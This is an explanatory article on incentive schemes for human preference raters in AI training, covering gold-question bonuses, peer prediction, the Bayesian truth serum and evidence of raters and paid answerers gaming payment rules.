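Economists analyse this arrangement with the principal-agent model. The principal (here, the AI company) offers a contract, and the agent (the rater) decides whether to accept it and how much care to take. Taking care requires effort that the company can't see, so the company has to base pay on a noisy signal of that effort, such as the rater's score on gold questions.

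Two 2025 papers on preference comparisons, *How Humans Help LLMs* and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, apply this model to raters. In both, the contract has to meet two conditions. The job must be worth taking, which economists call individual rationality, and careful work must pay better than careless work, which they call incentive compatibility. If the company offers base pay plus a bonus B for passing a test, the conditions are

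base pay + p_careful × B − cost of care ≥ value of the rater's next-best option

(p_careful − p_careless) × B ≥ cost of care

where p_careful and p_careless are the chances that a careful and a careless rater pass. Base pay doesn't appear in the second condition, because a careless rater receives it too.

### A bonus for eight out of ten

Suppose that doing a batch carefully costs a rater $6 in extra effort. A careful rater gets each gold question right 90% of the time, and a careless one guesses. The careful rater then has a 93% chance of passing by getting at least eight of the ten right, while the guesser has a 5.5% chance. Care therefore raises the chance of a bonus by 87.5 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $6 / 0.875, or $6.86, to cover the extra effort.

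On matters of taste, even careful raters often disagree with the key. Both papers give the example of two short histories of the bed, so alike that either choice would be reasonable. If careful raters match the key only 75% of the time, they pass the check 53% of the time, and the bonus must be at least $12.74.

The larger bonus doesn't have to cost the company more on average. Suppose the rater's next-best option is worth $20. With clear answers, the company can offer $19.62 in base pay and expect to pay a careful rater $6.38 in bonuses. On matters of taste, it can offer $19.30 and expect to pay $6.70. Both come to $26, but on matters of taste 47% of careful raters would miss the bonus through bad luck. Most people dislike that risk, so the company has to pay them extra to take it. *How Humans Help LLMs* shows that if raters cared only about average pay, the company would lose nothing by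 being unable to see their effort.

Paying for each correct gold answer instead can reduce the risk. A careful rater expects to get nine right and a guesser five, so at $1.50 per correct answer the careful rater expects to earn $6 more, which covers the $6 cost of care. On matters of taste the careful rater expects to get only 7.5 right, so the rate has to rise to $2.40.

| | Careful rater matches key 90% of the time | Careful rater matches key 75% of the time |
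|---|---|---|
| Smallest bonus for eight or more right | $6.86 | $12.74 |
| Standard deviation of a careful rater's bonus | $1.75 | $6.36 |
| Smallest payment per right answer | $1.50 | $2.40 |
| Standard deviation of a careful rater's total from these payments | $1.42 | $3.29 |

The drawback is that a guesser would earn $7.50 or $12 from these payments, compared with well under a dollar from the bonus. The company would have to cut base pay to offset the extra cost, which may be impossible if base pay is already near a legal minimum.

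### How quickly more checks help

The two papers measure how much the company loses by relying on n checks of a rater's work instead of seeing its quality directly. *How Humans Help LLMs* finds that under a linear contract, such as payment per correct answer, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that no other contract can make it shrink faster. With a single pass-or-fail bonus, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to about 25% of its previous level with a linear contract and 44% with the bonus.

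The loss from using a bonus falls slowly because raters can choose to be slightly less careful. If they could choose only between care and guesswork, as in the example above, the loss would fall exponentially, because a long test seldom gives the wrong result. With ten gold questions and a pass mark of eight, a rater whose accuracy slips from 90% to 85% sees the chance of passing fall from 93% to 82%. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 80, it falls only from 99.9% to 93%, so the longer test gives the rater less reason to stay at 90%.

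The company therefore has to raise the pass mark as it adds questions. With a mark of 86 out of 100, the rater with 90% accuracy still passes 93% of the time, while the one with 85% accuracy passes 46% of the time. Even then, raters who want to save effort will aim for an accuracy only a little above the mark, where passing still depends partly on luck.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* extends the result for bonuses to a wider range of quality measures. It also gives a reason to keep using bonuses: a pass mark gives the company clearer control over the quality raters will aim for. We can't tell from the mathematics which contract is better for a company with 20 gold questions, because it describes how fast the losses shrink, not how large they are at first.

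### Expert checks and repeated questions

A company can also check raters without preparing a key. It can have an expert judge a sample of their comparisons, or it can show a rater the same comparison twice and see whether the two choices match. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares these methods with a simple model in which a rater pays attention to a share η of comparisons and flips a coin for the rest. The chance that the rater's choice matches the expert's, or their own earlier one, is

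(1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how much a check reveals. If an expert and a fully attentive rater agree 75% of the time, c is 0.5. If the rater would repeat their own choice 99% of the time, c is 0.98. For a rater who pays attention to 90% of comparisons, the paper's formulas imply that a repeated question with c at 0.98 carries as much information as about 14 expert checks with c at 0.5.

Expert checks look expensive. On three of the paper's four preference datasets, it would take 100 to 500 checks to tell fully attentive raters from less attentive ones with reasonable confidence. That is a large part of the 1,000 comparisons a rater makes in a week in the paper's example, and a company that could afford so many expert judgements might as well use them as its data. The estimate is also optimistic, since it assumes that the tester knows exactly how the population's preferences divide on each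 comparison. On the fourth dataset, where most of the preferences were clear, far fewer checks were enough.

The case for repeated questions is weaker. The paper tested them only in simulations based on the four datasets, and the main simulations of contracts assumed that attentive raters contradict themselves 1% of the time. It also tried rates of up to 10%, which seem more realistic for close calls. A more serious problem is that the model assumes careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer response will be perfectly consistent without reading either one. Comparing the rater's answers with an expert's would reveal this, unless the expert also preferred longer responses.

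### What makes a good gold question

A good gold question has a clear answer and looks like the rest of the work, according to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. If the answer is unclear, a wrong choice doesn't show that a rater was careless. If the question stands out, raters can be careful only on that question. The paper recommends using between a few tens and about a hundred gold questions.

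The paper finds these pairs with a reward model, choosing those with the most confident predictions of which response people will prefer. On most of six preference datasets, the model's prediction matched the recorded choice for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs with the most confident predictions. The paper suggests that human experts then review the selected pairs. This seems wise, since even a 5% error rate would put about five wrong answers in an answer key of 100.

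The paper's experiment used 90 raters from Prolific, a site that supplies research participants. For each of nine prompts, many of them requests for help with something harmful, the raters chose the safer of two responses. Two of the nine were gold questions. For half the raters these looked like the others, and for the rest they included an instruction to choose a particular response. Raters who got both right earned a bonus of half the base pay. The table gives accuracy on the seven other questions.

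| Type of gold question | Raters who got both right | Raters who missed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The paper concludes that ordinary-looking gold questions identify good raters better. That is plausible, but the experiment was too small to show it. The two differences are 4.1 points apart, and with 45 raters in each half answering seven questions apiece, the standard error on that comparison is at least about 5 points.

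The experiment also can't show that gold questions made anyone more careful, because every rater had the chance of a bonus and there was no group without that chance for comparison. The comparison between the two types of question divides raters by how they performed, so it shows how well each type sorts raters, not how it affects them. Two questions are also too few for a strong incentive, since a guesser would pass 25% of the time.

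Using the clearest questions may not encourage care. The reward model gave the preferred response in these gold questions more than a 99.99% chance of winning. A rater might get such questions right at a glance and still guess on the difficult ones. It would be better to use questions whose answers are certain but take work to find, such as a choice between two fluent biographies, one of which gets a date wrong.

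### When performance pay improves the work

Ho and colleagues tested performance pay on four kinds of task on Mechanical Turk. Workers received $0.50 for each task, and some could earn another $1 for good work. In the proofreading task, for example, workers looked for 20 spelling mistakes that the researchers had added to an article. Those offered the bonus earned it if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found.

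| Task | Whether slower workers did better | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes found per minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Spotting differences between 20 pairs of pictures | Yes, 0.17 more right answers per minute | Significantly more right answers |
| Reading handwriting | No clear relation | No clear gain |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No clear relation | No clear gain |

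They conclude that performance pay works when extra effort improves the result. Workers without a bonus already read 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly, which left little to improve. Workers without a bonus got only 75.4% right on the speech task, but offering a bonus for reaching a pass mark didn't help at any of the three marks tried. Those workers seem to have reached the limit of their ability.

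Workers who take longer may just be more conscientious, so the relation between time and quality doesn't prove that extra time would help everyone. Four tasks are also not many to generalise from. But companies can test the idea cheaply by paying a few raters a fixed amount, recording the time they spend on each comparison, and checking whether the slower raters are more accurate on gold questions. We expect a clear relation where raters have to check facts or run code, and little or none where they compare two histories of the bed.

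The size of the bonus mattered more than the pass mark. A five-cent bonus did not improve proofreading, but each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found. Setting the pass mark at 25% or 75% of the mistakes others had found worked about equally well, but setting it at 100% produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

Workers who had to find 25% of the mistakes found by others caught 1.9 more than those who had to find five, though 25% of the 20 mistakes is also five. The first group didn't know how many mistakes there were, so they may have aimed higher to be safe. A company might get more care from raters by keeping the number of gold questions secret, but raters may trust a bonus less if they can't see how the company decides who gets it.

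Performance pay was also cheaper than a raise. Workers who received the extra $1 regardless of performance found as many mistakes as those who had to earn it, but cost $1.50 each instead of $0.97. The raise may have worked because workers feared their work would be rejected. Workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes when the researchers promised to pay anyone who found at least one.

Newer tests have found smaller effects. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, had 307 people decide whether building entrances in 100 photographs were accessible to someone in a wheelchair. Half were offered a £3 bonus on top of a £4.50 base payment if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right, the same rule as in the worked example. Those offered the bonus spent 27% longer on each photograph than the rest, but their accuracy was only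 about two percentage points higher, at 80.1% against 78.2%.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which people checked AI output, a task closer to rating. Without AI help, people offered a bonus for accuracy were right 68.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the rest. The difference is about one standard error, so the true effect could be zero or a gain of several percentage points. With AI help, the bonus group did slightly worse, but that difference wasn't significant either.

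These results fit a review, *Counting on Consensus* (2026), which concludes that whether bonuses work depends on how hard the task is and how clear the criteria are. But the results come from people who did most of the work themselves. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show that when workers can copy from an AI, pay based only on accuracy gets more expensive as the AI improves.

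### What the answer key rewards

A bonus for matching the key rewards whatever the key marks as right. In the wheelchair experiment, one researcher had labelled the photographs using detailed rules, which required a ramp to have a handrail and allowed a doorstep up to two centimetres high. One group of participants saw these rules, a second saw a shorter version without the handrail requirement or the two-centimetre limit, and a third was told only that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help.

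Participants given the full rules were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the shorter version and 74.9% for the general instruction. Most of the gain therefore came from details that were also used to make the answer key. Laux and colleagues credit the clear instructions, which is fair if the company wants those rules applied. But participants who accepted a ramp without a handrail lost marks even if they had looked carefully and a wheelchair user could have managed it. Under the bonus rule, someone who was right 85.6% of the time would earn the bonus 84% of the time, and someone at 74.9% would earn it about 52% of the time, though both might have been equally careful.

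The same thing can happen with pleasing answers. Suppose a user insists on a false claim, one response agrees and the other corrects the user, and whoever wrote the key preferred the friendlier response. A rater who checks the facts will usually be marked wrong. The table again uses the bonus of $6.86 for eight right out of ten, on the assumption that a careful rater identifies the better response 90% of the time, including on questions where the key is wrong.

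| Wrong answers in the key | Chance that the careful rater passes | What care adds to the expected bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | $6.00 |
| 1 | 79% | $5.06 |
| 2 | 50% | $3.09 |
| 3 | 14% | $0.59 |

Care costs a rater $6, so at this bonus a single wrong answer in the key makes it not worthwhile. With three wrong answers, a rater who learned to choose the pleasing response on those questions would still pass 93% of the time and expect to earn $5.42 more per batch than one who stuck to the facts. The company could raise the bonus, but that would also increase the reward for learning to match the key's errors. Even if no rater learns to do this, a company that dismisses people with low scores will tend to keep raters who already prefer the pleasing responses.

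Using a reward model to pick gold questions may make this worse. If earlier raters liked responses that agreed with the user, the model may predict with high confidence that the agreeable response is better. Those pairs would go into the answer key, and the company would pay its next raters to make the same mistake. An expert reviewing the pairs might catch the mistake, but only by checking the facts, not just judging which response seems better.

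A rater who disagrees with the key may not have made a mistake. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters' judgements, which it calls extension, evidence and authority. If raters extend the company's judgement, a key written by the company is the right standard. If their choices are evidence about some fact, the key should rest on the best independent evidence of that fact. If they have authority of their own, for example as representatives of the public, penalising them for unexpected choices defeats the purpose of asking them.

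A company that wants factual accuracy can use an answer key that doesn't depend on people who might be swayed by a pleasing answer. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, a study of how people judge news, researchers offered half the participants $0.50 for getting 13 of 16 headlines right and $1 for 15, using the verdicts of non-partisan fact-checkers as the key. Someone who guessed would have had about a 1% chance of earning anything. An AI company could similarly check claims against reliable sources, then give raters pairs in which one response agrees with a false claim and the other corrects it. Raters would lose money by choosing the pleasing response on those questions.

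This doesn't help with tone, style or anything else where there is no fact to check. For subjective decisions, *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) suggests assessing raters' performance with open-ended questions. A rater might explain in a sentence or two why one condolence letter is kinder than another. But somebody still has to judge the explanation, and the rater can learn that person's tastes too. A company that wants to avoid both an answer key and a reviewer can pay raters according to how their answers compare with one another's.

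## Paying raters for agreement with one another

The simplest way to pay raters without an answer key is to give two of them the same comparison and pay both if they choose the same response. The company doesn't need an expert to decide which response is better. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 payment rules for answers that nobody can check, and traces this rule to a computer game from 2004. Two players saw the same picture, typed words to describe it and scored when their words matched, which gave researchers cheap labels for images.

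Paying for agreement can reward care because careful raters agree with one another more often than guessers do. Suppose again that doing a batch of 200 comparisons carefully costs a rater $6 in extra effort. If two careful raters agree 70% of the time, and a guesser agrees with anyone 50% of the time, a rater paired with a careful one gets 40 more matches by being careful than by guessing. A payment of 15 cents per match would cover the extra effort.

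### How often raters agree

OpenAI reported that the people who compared responses for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Two people guessing would agree half the time, so 73% is slightly less than halfway from guesswork to perfect agreement. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study agreed with the majority 66.2% of the time.

If raters made mistakes independently, 73% agreement would mean that each of them picked the better response about 84% of the time. But raters who all liked long or friendly responses would also agree often, however many factual errors they missed, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether raters agree because they know which response is better or because they have the same tastes.

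Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding a real opinion, especially on the questions of value that matter most for training. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets of human feedback, the majority's verdict about harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts. If raters were paid for matching the majority, the answer that earned money on those prompts would depend on whether the company had kept the inconsistent raters.

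### An expert in the minority

Suppose one response is warm and fluent but contains a factual error, and the other is blunter and correct. An expert rater spots the error and expects 70% of the other raters to miss it and choose the pleasing response. Choosing that response would then earn the payment 70% of the time, compared with 30% for the correct one. If 20 of the 200 comparisons in a batch are like this, at 15 cents a match, honesty would cost the expert $1.20 on average.

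Comparing the expert with more people makes this worse. If the company pays the expert for matching the majority of five other raters, choosing the pleasing response earns the payment 84% of the time.

Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognises the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx but types "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. At best, paying for agreement collects what everybody already knows. An expert who spots an error will still answer honestly if they wrongly assume that everyone else has seen it too, but a company can hardly count on its experts making that mistake.

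On Google Answers and Mahalo Answers, the asker usually had the final say on an answer, and nobody paid answerers for agreeing with one another. An answerer who contradicted a popular belief therefore usually had to convince only one person, and could present the evidence in the answer. This didn't always work, as West found with the misattributed quotation. But a rater who clicks on the correct response can't point out the error to the other raters before they choose.

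### Scoring a prediction instead of a match

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller whose record is excellent. The buyer still expects the next customer to be happy, so a payment for agreement would discourage an honest complaint. The paper proposes a rule called peer prediction to solve this problem.

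Under their rule, the company treats each rater's choice as evidence about what another rater will choose. It works out the probability of each possible choice by the second rater, given what the first one chose, and pays the first rater according to how well those probabilities predicted the second rater's actual choice. One version of the payment is

payment = a + b × ln P(second rater's choice, given first rater's choice)

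where ln is the natural logarithm and a and b are constants. The company can raise b to reward more effort and raise a to avoid negative payments.

In the example, suppose the company knows that a rater who spots the error has a 30% chance of being paired with someone who chooses the correct response, while a rater who misses it has a 15% chance. With a set at $1.90 and b at $1, the payments are:

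| First rater's choice | Second rater chooses correct response | Second rater chooses pleasing response | Average expected by a rater who saw the error | Average expected by a rater who missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | $0.70 | $1.54 | $1.29 | $1.42 |
| Pleasing response | $0.00 | $1.74 | $1.22 | $1.48 |

Both kinds of rater now do best by being honest. The expert still expects most people to choose the pleasing response, but the company has already allowed for that in the payments.

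The expert gains only seven cents by being honest, and the gain depends on the company's estimates. An expert who believes that fewer than about 22% of the others will spot this error expects to earn more by choosing the pleasing response. The proof that honesty pays assumes that the company and the raters start with the same beliefs, that each rater's only private information is their own view of the item, that raters care only about their average payment, and that the other raters are honest.

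That last assumption matters because honesty isn't the only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. If everyone always chooses the pleasing response, they all earn $1.74, more than they could expect to earn by being honest. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because the choices no longer depend on what the raters have seen. Raters can also reach it without reading the responses carefully.

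Miller and colleagues acknowledge a further problem when raters know something about the person they will be compared with. They cite Prendergast's yes-man, and note that no payment rule of this kind can separate an employee's own opinion from a guess at the boss's opinion. A rater who has learned that colleagues like headings is in a similar position.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also from 2004, doesn't require the company to know any of these probabilities. Each rater chooses a response and also predicts what share of the others will choose each one. The choice then earns a score of

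ln(share who chose it / average share predicted for it)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, even if few people chose it. Suppose 30% choose the correct response and the average prediction for it was 20%. That choice scores ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41. If the average prediction for the pleasing response was 80%, that choice scores ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. The expert is in the minority and still comes out ahead.

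The rule can reward common answers as well as unusual ones. A rater who missed the error might expect only 15% to choose the correct response, and expect the average prediction to be slightly higher, at 17%, because a few of the others saw something in its favour. On those estimates, the correct response would score −0.13 and the pleasing one 0.02, so this rater should also answer honestly. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so they expect those who disagree to underestimate how common that opinion is.

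A second score rewards accurate predictions, so that raters have a reason to take them seriously. It adds up, over the possible answers,

actual share × ln(predicted share / actual share)

and is highest, at zero, when the prediction is exactly right. In the example, someone who predicted 30% for the correct response scores zero and someone who predicted 15% scores −0.07.

The serum is meant to reward honesty, which is different from accuracy. If the same 70% choose the pleasing response but raters had predicted only 60%, that choice scores 0.15 and the correct one scores −0.29. This could easily happen if raters like flattery more than they expect others to. The expert who foresees this would lose money by reporting the error.

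Prelec's proof also assumes that raters start with the same beliefs, and it needs many raters for each question. That is expensive for preference comparisons, which companies often show to only one or two people. Later versions work with as few as two or three raters. But Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that in one version for small groups, raters can earn the maximum reward by all blindly giving the same answer. Lehmann notes that even in the original, raters can coordinate on dishonest answers that pay at least as well as honest ones.

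### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh dealt with blind agreement by using several tasks at once. They also wanted a rule that rewards effort, since a rater has no opinion about a comparison until they have done the work of reading it. As Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, restate the rule, two raters earn a point if they agree on a comparison they have both judged. They lose a point if the first rater's choice on a second comparison matches the other's choice on a third. On average, the payment is

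P(agree on the same comparison) − P(agree on different comparisons)

If both raters always choose the response on the left, they agree 100% of the time on both the same comparison and different ones, so they earn nothing. Careful raters who agree 70% of the time on the same comparison and 50% on different ones earn an average of 0.20 points. Raters must not know which comparisons will count towards the bonus and which towards the penalty.

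When there are two possible answers, raters earn the most in the equilibrium where they make an honest effort. The proof requires that the tasks be alike except for what raters observe in them, and that a careful rater be at least as likely to be right as wrong. The expert's comparison doesn't meet the second condition, because 70% of the other raters get it wrong.

Whether the expert still gains by honesty depends on how the company records the choices. Suppose it records only "left" or "right" and puts the responses in random order, so each side wins half the time overall. If the pleasing response is on the left, choosing it matches 70% of raters on this comparison and 50% on others, a gain of 0.20. Choosing the correct response matches 30% of raters on this comparison and 50% on others, a loss of 0.20. The expert is no better off than under simple payment for agreement.

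Suppose the company can label one response in each pair as agreeing with the user and the other as correcting them. With the probabilities in the peer-prediction example, raters choose the correction about 18% of the time overall. A rater who chooses it here gains 0.30 − 0.18, or 0.12, while one who chooses the agreeing response loses the same amount. The rule now subtracts the raters' general preference for responses that agree with the user. But the company has to label the responses first, and the labels remove only that bias.

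Scales with more than two points are also a problem. A rater who thinks an essay deserves two out of five knows that a colleague may well give it one or three. Under the simple rule, raters could earn more by treating neighbouring scores as the same, such as by reporting one whenever they mean one or two. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 scores that students on large online courses had given one another's answers to 104 questions. The condition that rules out such merging held for about a third of the questions with three possible scores and for none of the questions with more than three.

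Their alternative, called correlated agreement, counts two scores as matching if they occur together more often than chance would predict:

P(first gives i and second gives j) − P(first gives i) × P(second gives j) > 0

Honesty then pays at least as much as any other strategy, and answering without looking earns nothing on average. A company can estimate these probabilities from the raters' reports, but the number of tasks the proof requires grows with the cube of the number of options. An eight-point scale like the one used for early versions of Claude would need about 64 times as many tasks as a choice between two responses.

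A harder problem is that raters can agree on the wrong thing. Shnayder and colleagues point out that students might grade essays by length, which takes little effort and produces more agreement than judging quality. If two raters always choose the longer response, they agree 100% of the time on the same comparison and, with responses in random order, 50% on different ones. They earn 0.50 points, compared with 0.20 for careful raters. They can do this without discussing it because length is an obvious feature. The mathematics guarantees that careful rating earns more only if raters agree more strongly, after allowing for chance, on quality than on anything else they could look at, which is a lot to assume for preference comparisons.

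### What people did under these rules

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested a form of peer prediction on more than 3,000 Mechanical Turk workers. In a Halloween story, each player secretly received one of two kinds of sweet from a house that gave them out in unknown proportions. The players then reported which kind they had received, and most groups were paid according to how their members' claims compared. Under one payment rule, players who all claimed the same sweet every time earned $1.20 or $1.50 each per round, while honest players earned about $0.91.

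When uninformative claims paid more, most players came to make them. Changing the payments to discourage these claims made them less common but didn't make players honest. Most players whose pay didn't depend on others' claims told the truth throughout, so peer prediction made the information worse.

The experiment favoured gaming, because the same few people played together for 20 or 30 rounds and the instructions presented false claims as acceptable. Players could be honest without effort because they already knew which sweet they had, whereas a rater has to read two responses first, and flat pay does not reward careful reading.

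An experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, which Lehmann describes, is more informative about effort. Participants had to identify the correct box out of two, and could do extra unpaid tasks to draw marbles as evidence. Those who bet on the correct answer did the most extra tasks, those who bet on other participants' answers did fewer, and those on a flat fee did the fewest. More evidence led to more accurate answers. The researchers explained the payments in full, which is rare in such tests. But in another study, a similar betting rule made no difference to honesty.

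In many experiments on the truth serum, researchers told participants that honest answers would earn the most but didn't explain the mathematics. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and reports two experiments that compared it with decisions about real money.

| Decision | Real money | Hypothetical question | Hypothetical, told honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of earnings donated | 44% | 77% | 47% |
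| Share voting for a group donation | 40% | 81% | 66% |

The statement removed about 90% of the exaggeration in the first case and 37% in the second. Lehmann considers the method effective overall, but a registered replication of another experiment found no significant difference between people paid under the truth serum and people paid a flat amount. The promise may also be false, because honesty pays best only if others are honest and the other assumptions hold. Raters who do thousands of comparisons have enough time to discover whether it is false.

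There is little field evidence on these rules. A related rule slightly improved students' grading of one another's work in a real class, and another trial found a similar gain in online workers' self-reported data. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend any of them yet, mainly because participants rarely understand how the rules work.

### Newer rules and language models as raters

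Most of the proofs assume that an extra point is worth the same to a rater at any score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) show why this is a problem in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. A rater who must score above 60 to keep the job cares about the chance of passing, and might prefer a dishonest strategy that improves that chance but lowers the average score. They look for rules under which honesty gives at least as good a chance of reaching every possible score as any other strategy, and find that no existing rule does so without strong assumptions. Their new rule, enforced agreement, does so when there are two possible answers. The rule would suit companies that use cut-offs or pass-mark bonuses.

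*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models instead of human raters. A developer can use the scores as rewards in training or to sort a model's answers into better and worse examples. A model can follow a payment rule that would confuse a person, which removes one of the main practical objections. The first proof again assumes that all participants share starting beliefs. A second proof drops this assumption if the pool of participants is large and diverse. That may be hard to arrange, because models trained on much the same text can share the same errors, and adding more of them wouldn't make the pool much more diverse.

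### Mixing in a trusted judgement

A company could also include a few experts among the raters without revealing who they are. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that if each task has even a small chance of going to a trusted rater who reports honestly and is right more than half the time, honest effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium under their rule. The proof doesn't require the company to know which raters are trusted.

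A company that can get trusted judgements of some comparisons may not need to check raters against one another. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied a rule that compares a random sample of a rater's work with a trusted evaluator's judgement and pays a fixed amount for the rest. They found that this rule gave stronger incentives than a large set of peer-prediction rules, with fewer trusted judgements. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at scale, but a company can check fewer comparisons if it pays more for each one it checks.

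Under such a rule, the rater who spots the error in the pleasing response has a good reason to report it, as long as the trusted expert spots it too.

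## How paid answerers and raters get round the rules

Fenda, the Chinese app for paid audio answers, gave askers a share of listeners' fees to encourage questions that many people wanted answered. This worked, but a few users also began asking questions for profit, and others seem to have paired up to make an answerer look popular.

Jan and colleagues collected 212,082 answers from Fenda's first eleven weeks and 9,199 from Whale, a similar American app where people answered on video. The average asker on Fenda lost $1.95, but 40% of questions made the asker a profit because some experts charged little and still drew an audience.

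### Askers in it for the money

To find people who were asking for profit, Jan and colleagues picked out everyone who had asked more than 100 questions. An earlier version of the study, Jan, Wang and colleagues' (2017) *Analyzing Payment Based Question and Answering Service*, gives the average as 2.27. The 111 heavy askers made up 0.13% of all askers but posted 11% of the questions, about 210 each. They directed nearly all of these questions to experts, and chose experts who charged little. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the first two and Fenda's commission.

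| Average per answer | Experts the heavy askers chose | Other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $0.80 | $2.49 |
| Listeners | 15.5 | 23.0 |
| Asker's share of listening fees | $0.98 | $1.45 |
| Asker's profit or loss | $0.18 profit | $1.04 loss |

The most active asker posted more than 1,300 questions in two months and made $194.20, or about 15 cents a question. If each question took a minute to write, that is roughly $9 an hour.

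The heavy askers did less harm than people who hand in worthless work, because they still had to think of questions that strangers would pay to hear answered. The main harm they did was probably to take up experts' time.

### Pairs who may have colluded

To find collusion, Jan and colleagues compared the number of questions each person answered with the largest number that came from a single asker. If the two numbers were close, they treated the pair as suspicious. One answerer answered 435 questions, of which 309 came from an asker who never put a question to anyone else. Those 309 questions cost $0.16 each, compared with an average of $0.25 for the answerer's other questions.

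If the asker and answerer were working together, they lost only Fenda's 10% commission on each question, about $5 for all 309. In return, the answerer looked busy and popular. The asker earned $244 from listeners, and the answerer made $689.90 in total.

The same test would flag a devoted fan, or an interviewer working openly with an expert. It could also miss some colluders. Jan and colleagues started with Fenda's list of experts and worked outwards from each answerer to the people who had asked them questions, so they would not have found ordinary users who dealt only with one another. They describe a few suspicious pairs but don't estimate how many there were in total.

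Whale had a similar pair, in which one person gave 18 of their 31 answers to the same asker, but it had no heavy askers. Jan and colleagues attribute the lack of heavy askers to Whale's payment rule. Askers earned money only if listeners used coins they had bought, and Whale gave away free coins every day. Their explanation is sensible, but the lack could easily be chance, because the Whale data include only 1,371 askers and at Fenda's rate we would expect about two of them to be heavy askers.

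### The cheapest way to get paid

People tend to find the easiest way to satisfy a payment rule. When answerers on Fenda did this, listeners still got something they had chosen to buy. When raters do it, the company may get nothing useful and may not notice.

| What the company pays for | Cheapest way to earn it |
|---|---|
| Finished tasks | Rush, or submit nonsense |
| Hours on the clock | Work slowly, or leave a task open |
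| Work from a high-wage country | Buy or rent an account there |
| Written explanations | Paste them from a chatbot |
| Choices that match a key or other raters | Copy a language model's choices |

Scale AI ran a programme meant to have experts train Google's models. According to internal documents that Inc obtained and Futurism described, between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT. Former contractors said that many of them still got paid because Scale could hardly catch them all. Some who were caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

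Raters paid by the hour have a reason to pad their hours instead. Padding is harder to document than nonsense, because a time log looks the same whether a rater is reading slowly or taking a break.

Differences in pay between countries have created a market in accounts. Outlier, owned by Scale AI, bases pay on what is customary in each country, so a Canadian account can earn more than a Kenyan one for the same work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes people trading accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. One man said he prepared ten new accounts a day for work. To open one, he asked for a Spanish resident's phone number and identity document and used an internet connection that appeared to come from a Spanish home. Other people rent accounts from their owners. A worker in Kenya said the owner of a Canadian account gave him half the earnings. Some of these claims may be sales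 talk, since the reporters paid $100 for an account they never received.

The same Kenyan worker said that poor work was what got accounts suspended, so people who rent accounts have a reason to be careful. But the company no longer knows who is rating, and the account's qualifications and reputation score may belong to someone who has never seen the task.

### How many people use AI

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to summarise texts. More recent figures vary widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk as probable AI users.

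Researchers flagged survey participants who admitted using AI, who both copied a passage of the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted at least as many times as there were open questions. They couldn't confirm that any particular person had used AI. Of the Mechanical Turk participants, 40.8% had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators may have been running many accounts. Every participant had an approval rate above 98%, which shows that a high score does little to protect a buyer.

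These people were answering survey questions, whereas raters compare model responses, which may take only a click. But the survey also included a multiple-choice question that tested whether people had understood a passage. Only 67.4% of suspected AI users got it right, compared with 90.9% of the others. Three leading chatbots all answered it correctly when Xu and Malkin tried them, so the suspected users had probably let AI do the writing and clicked through the rest themselves. If raters do the same, they could submit a polished explanation for a choice they made carelessly.

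A minimum time per task would not have caught the suspected users, who took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant.

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid crowd workers for written answers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. This figure doesn't show what share of workers used AI. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

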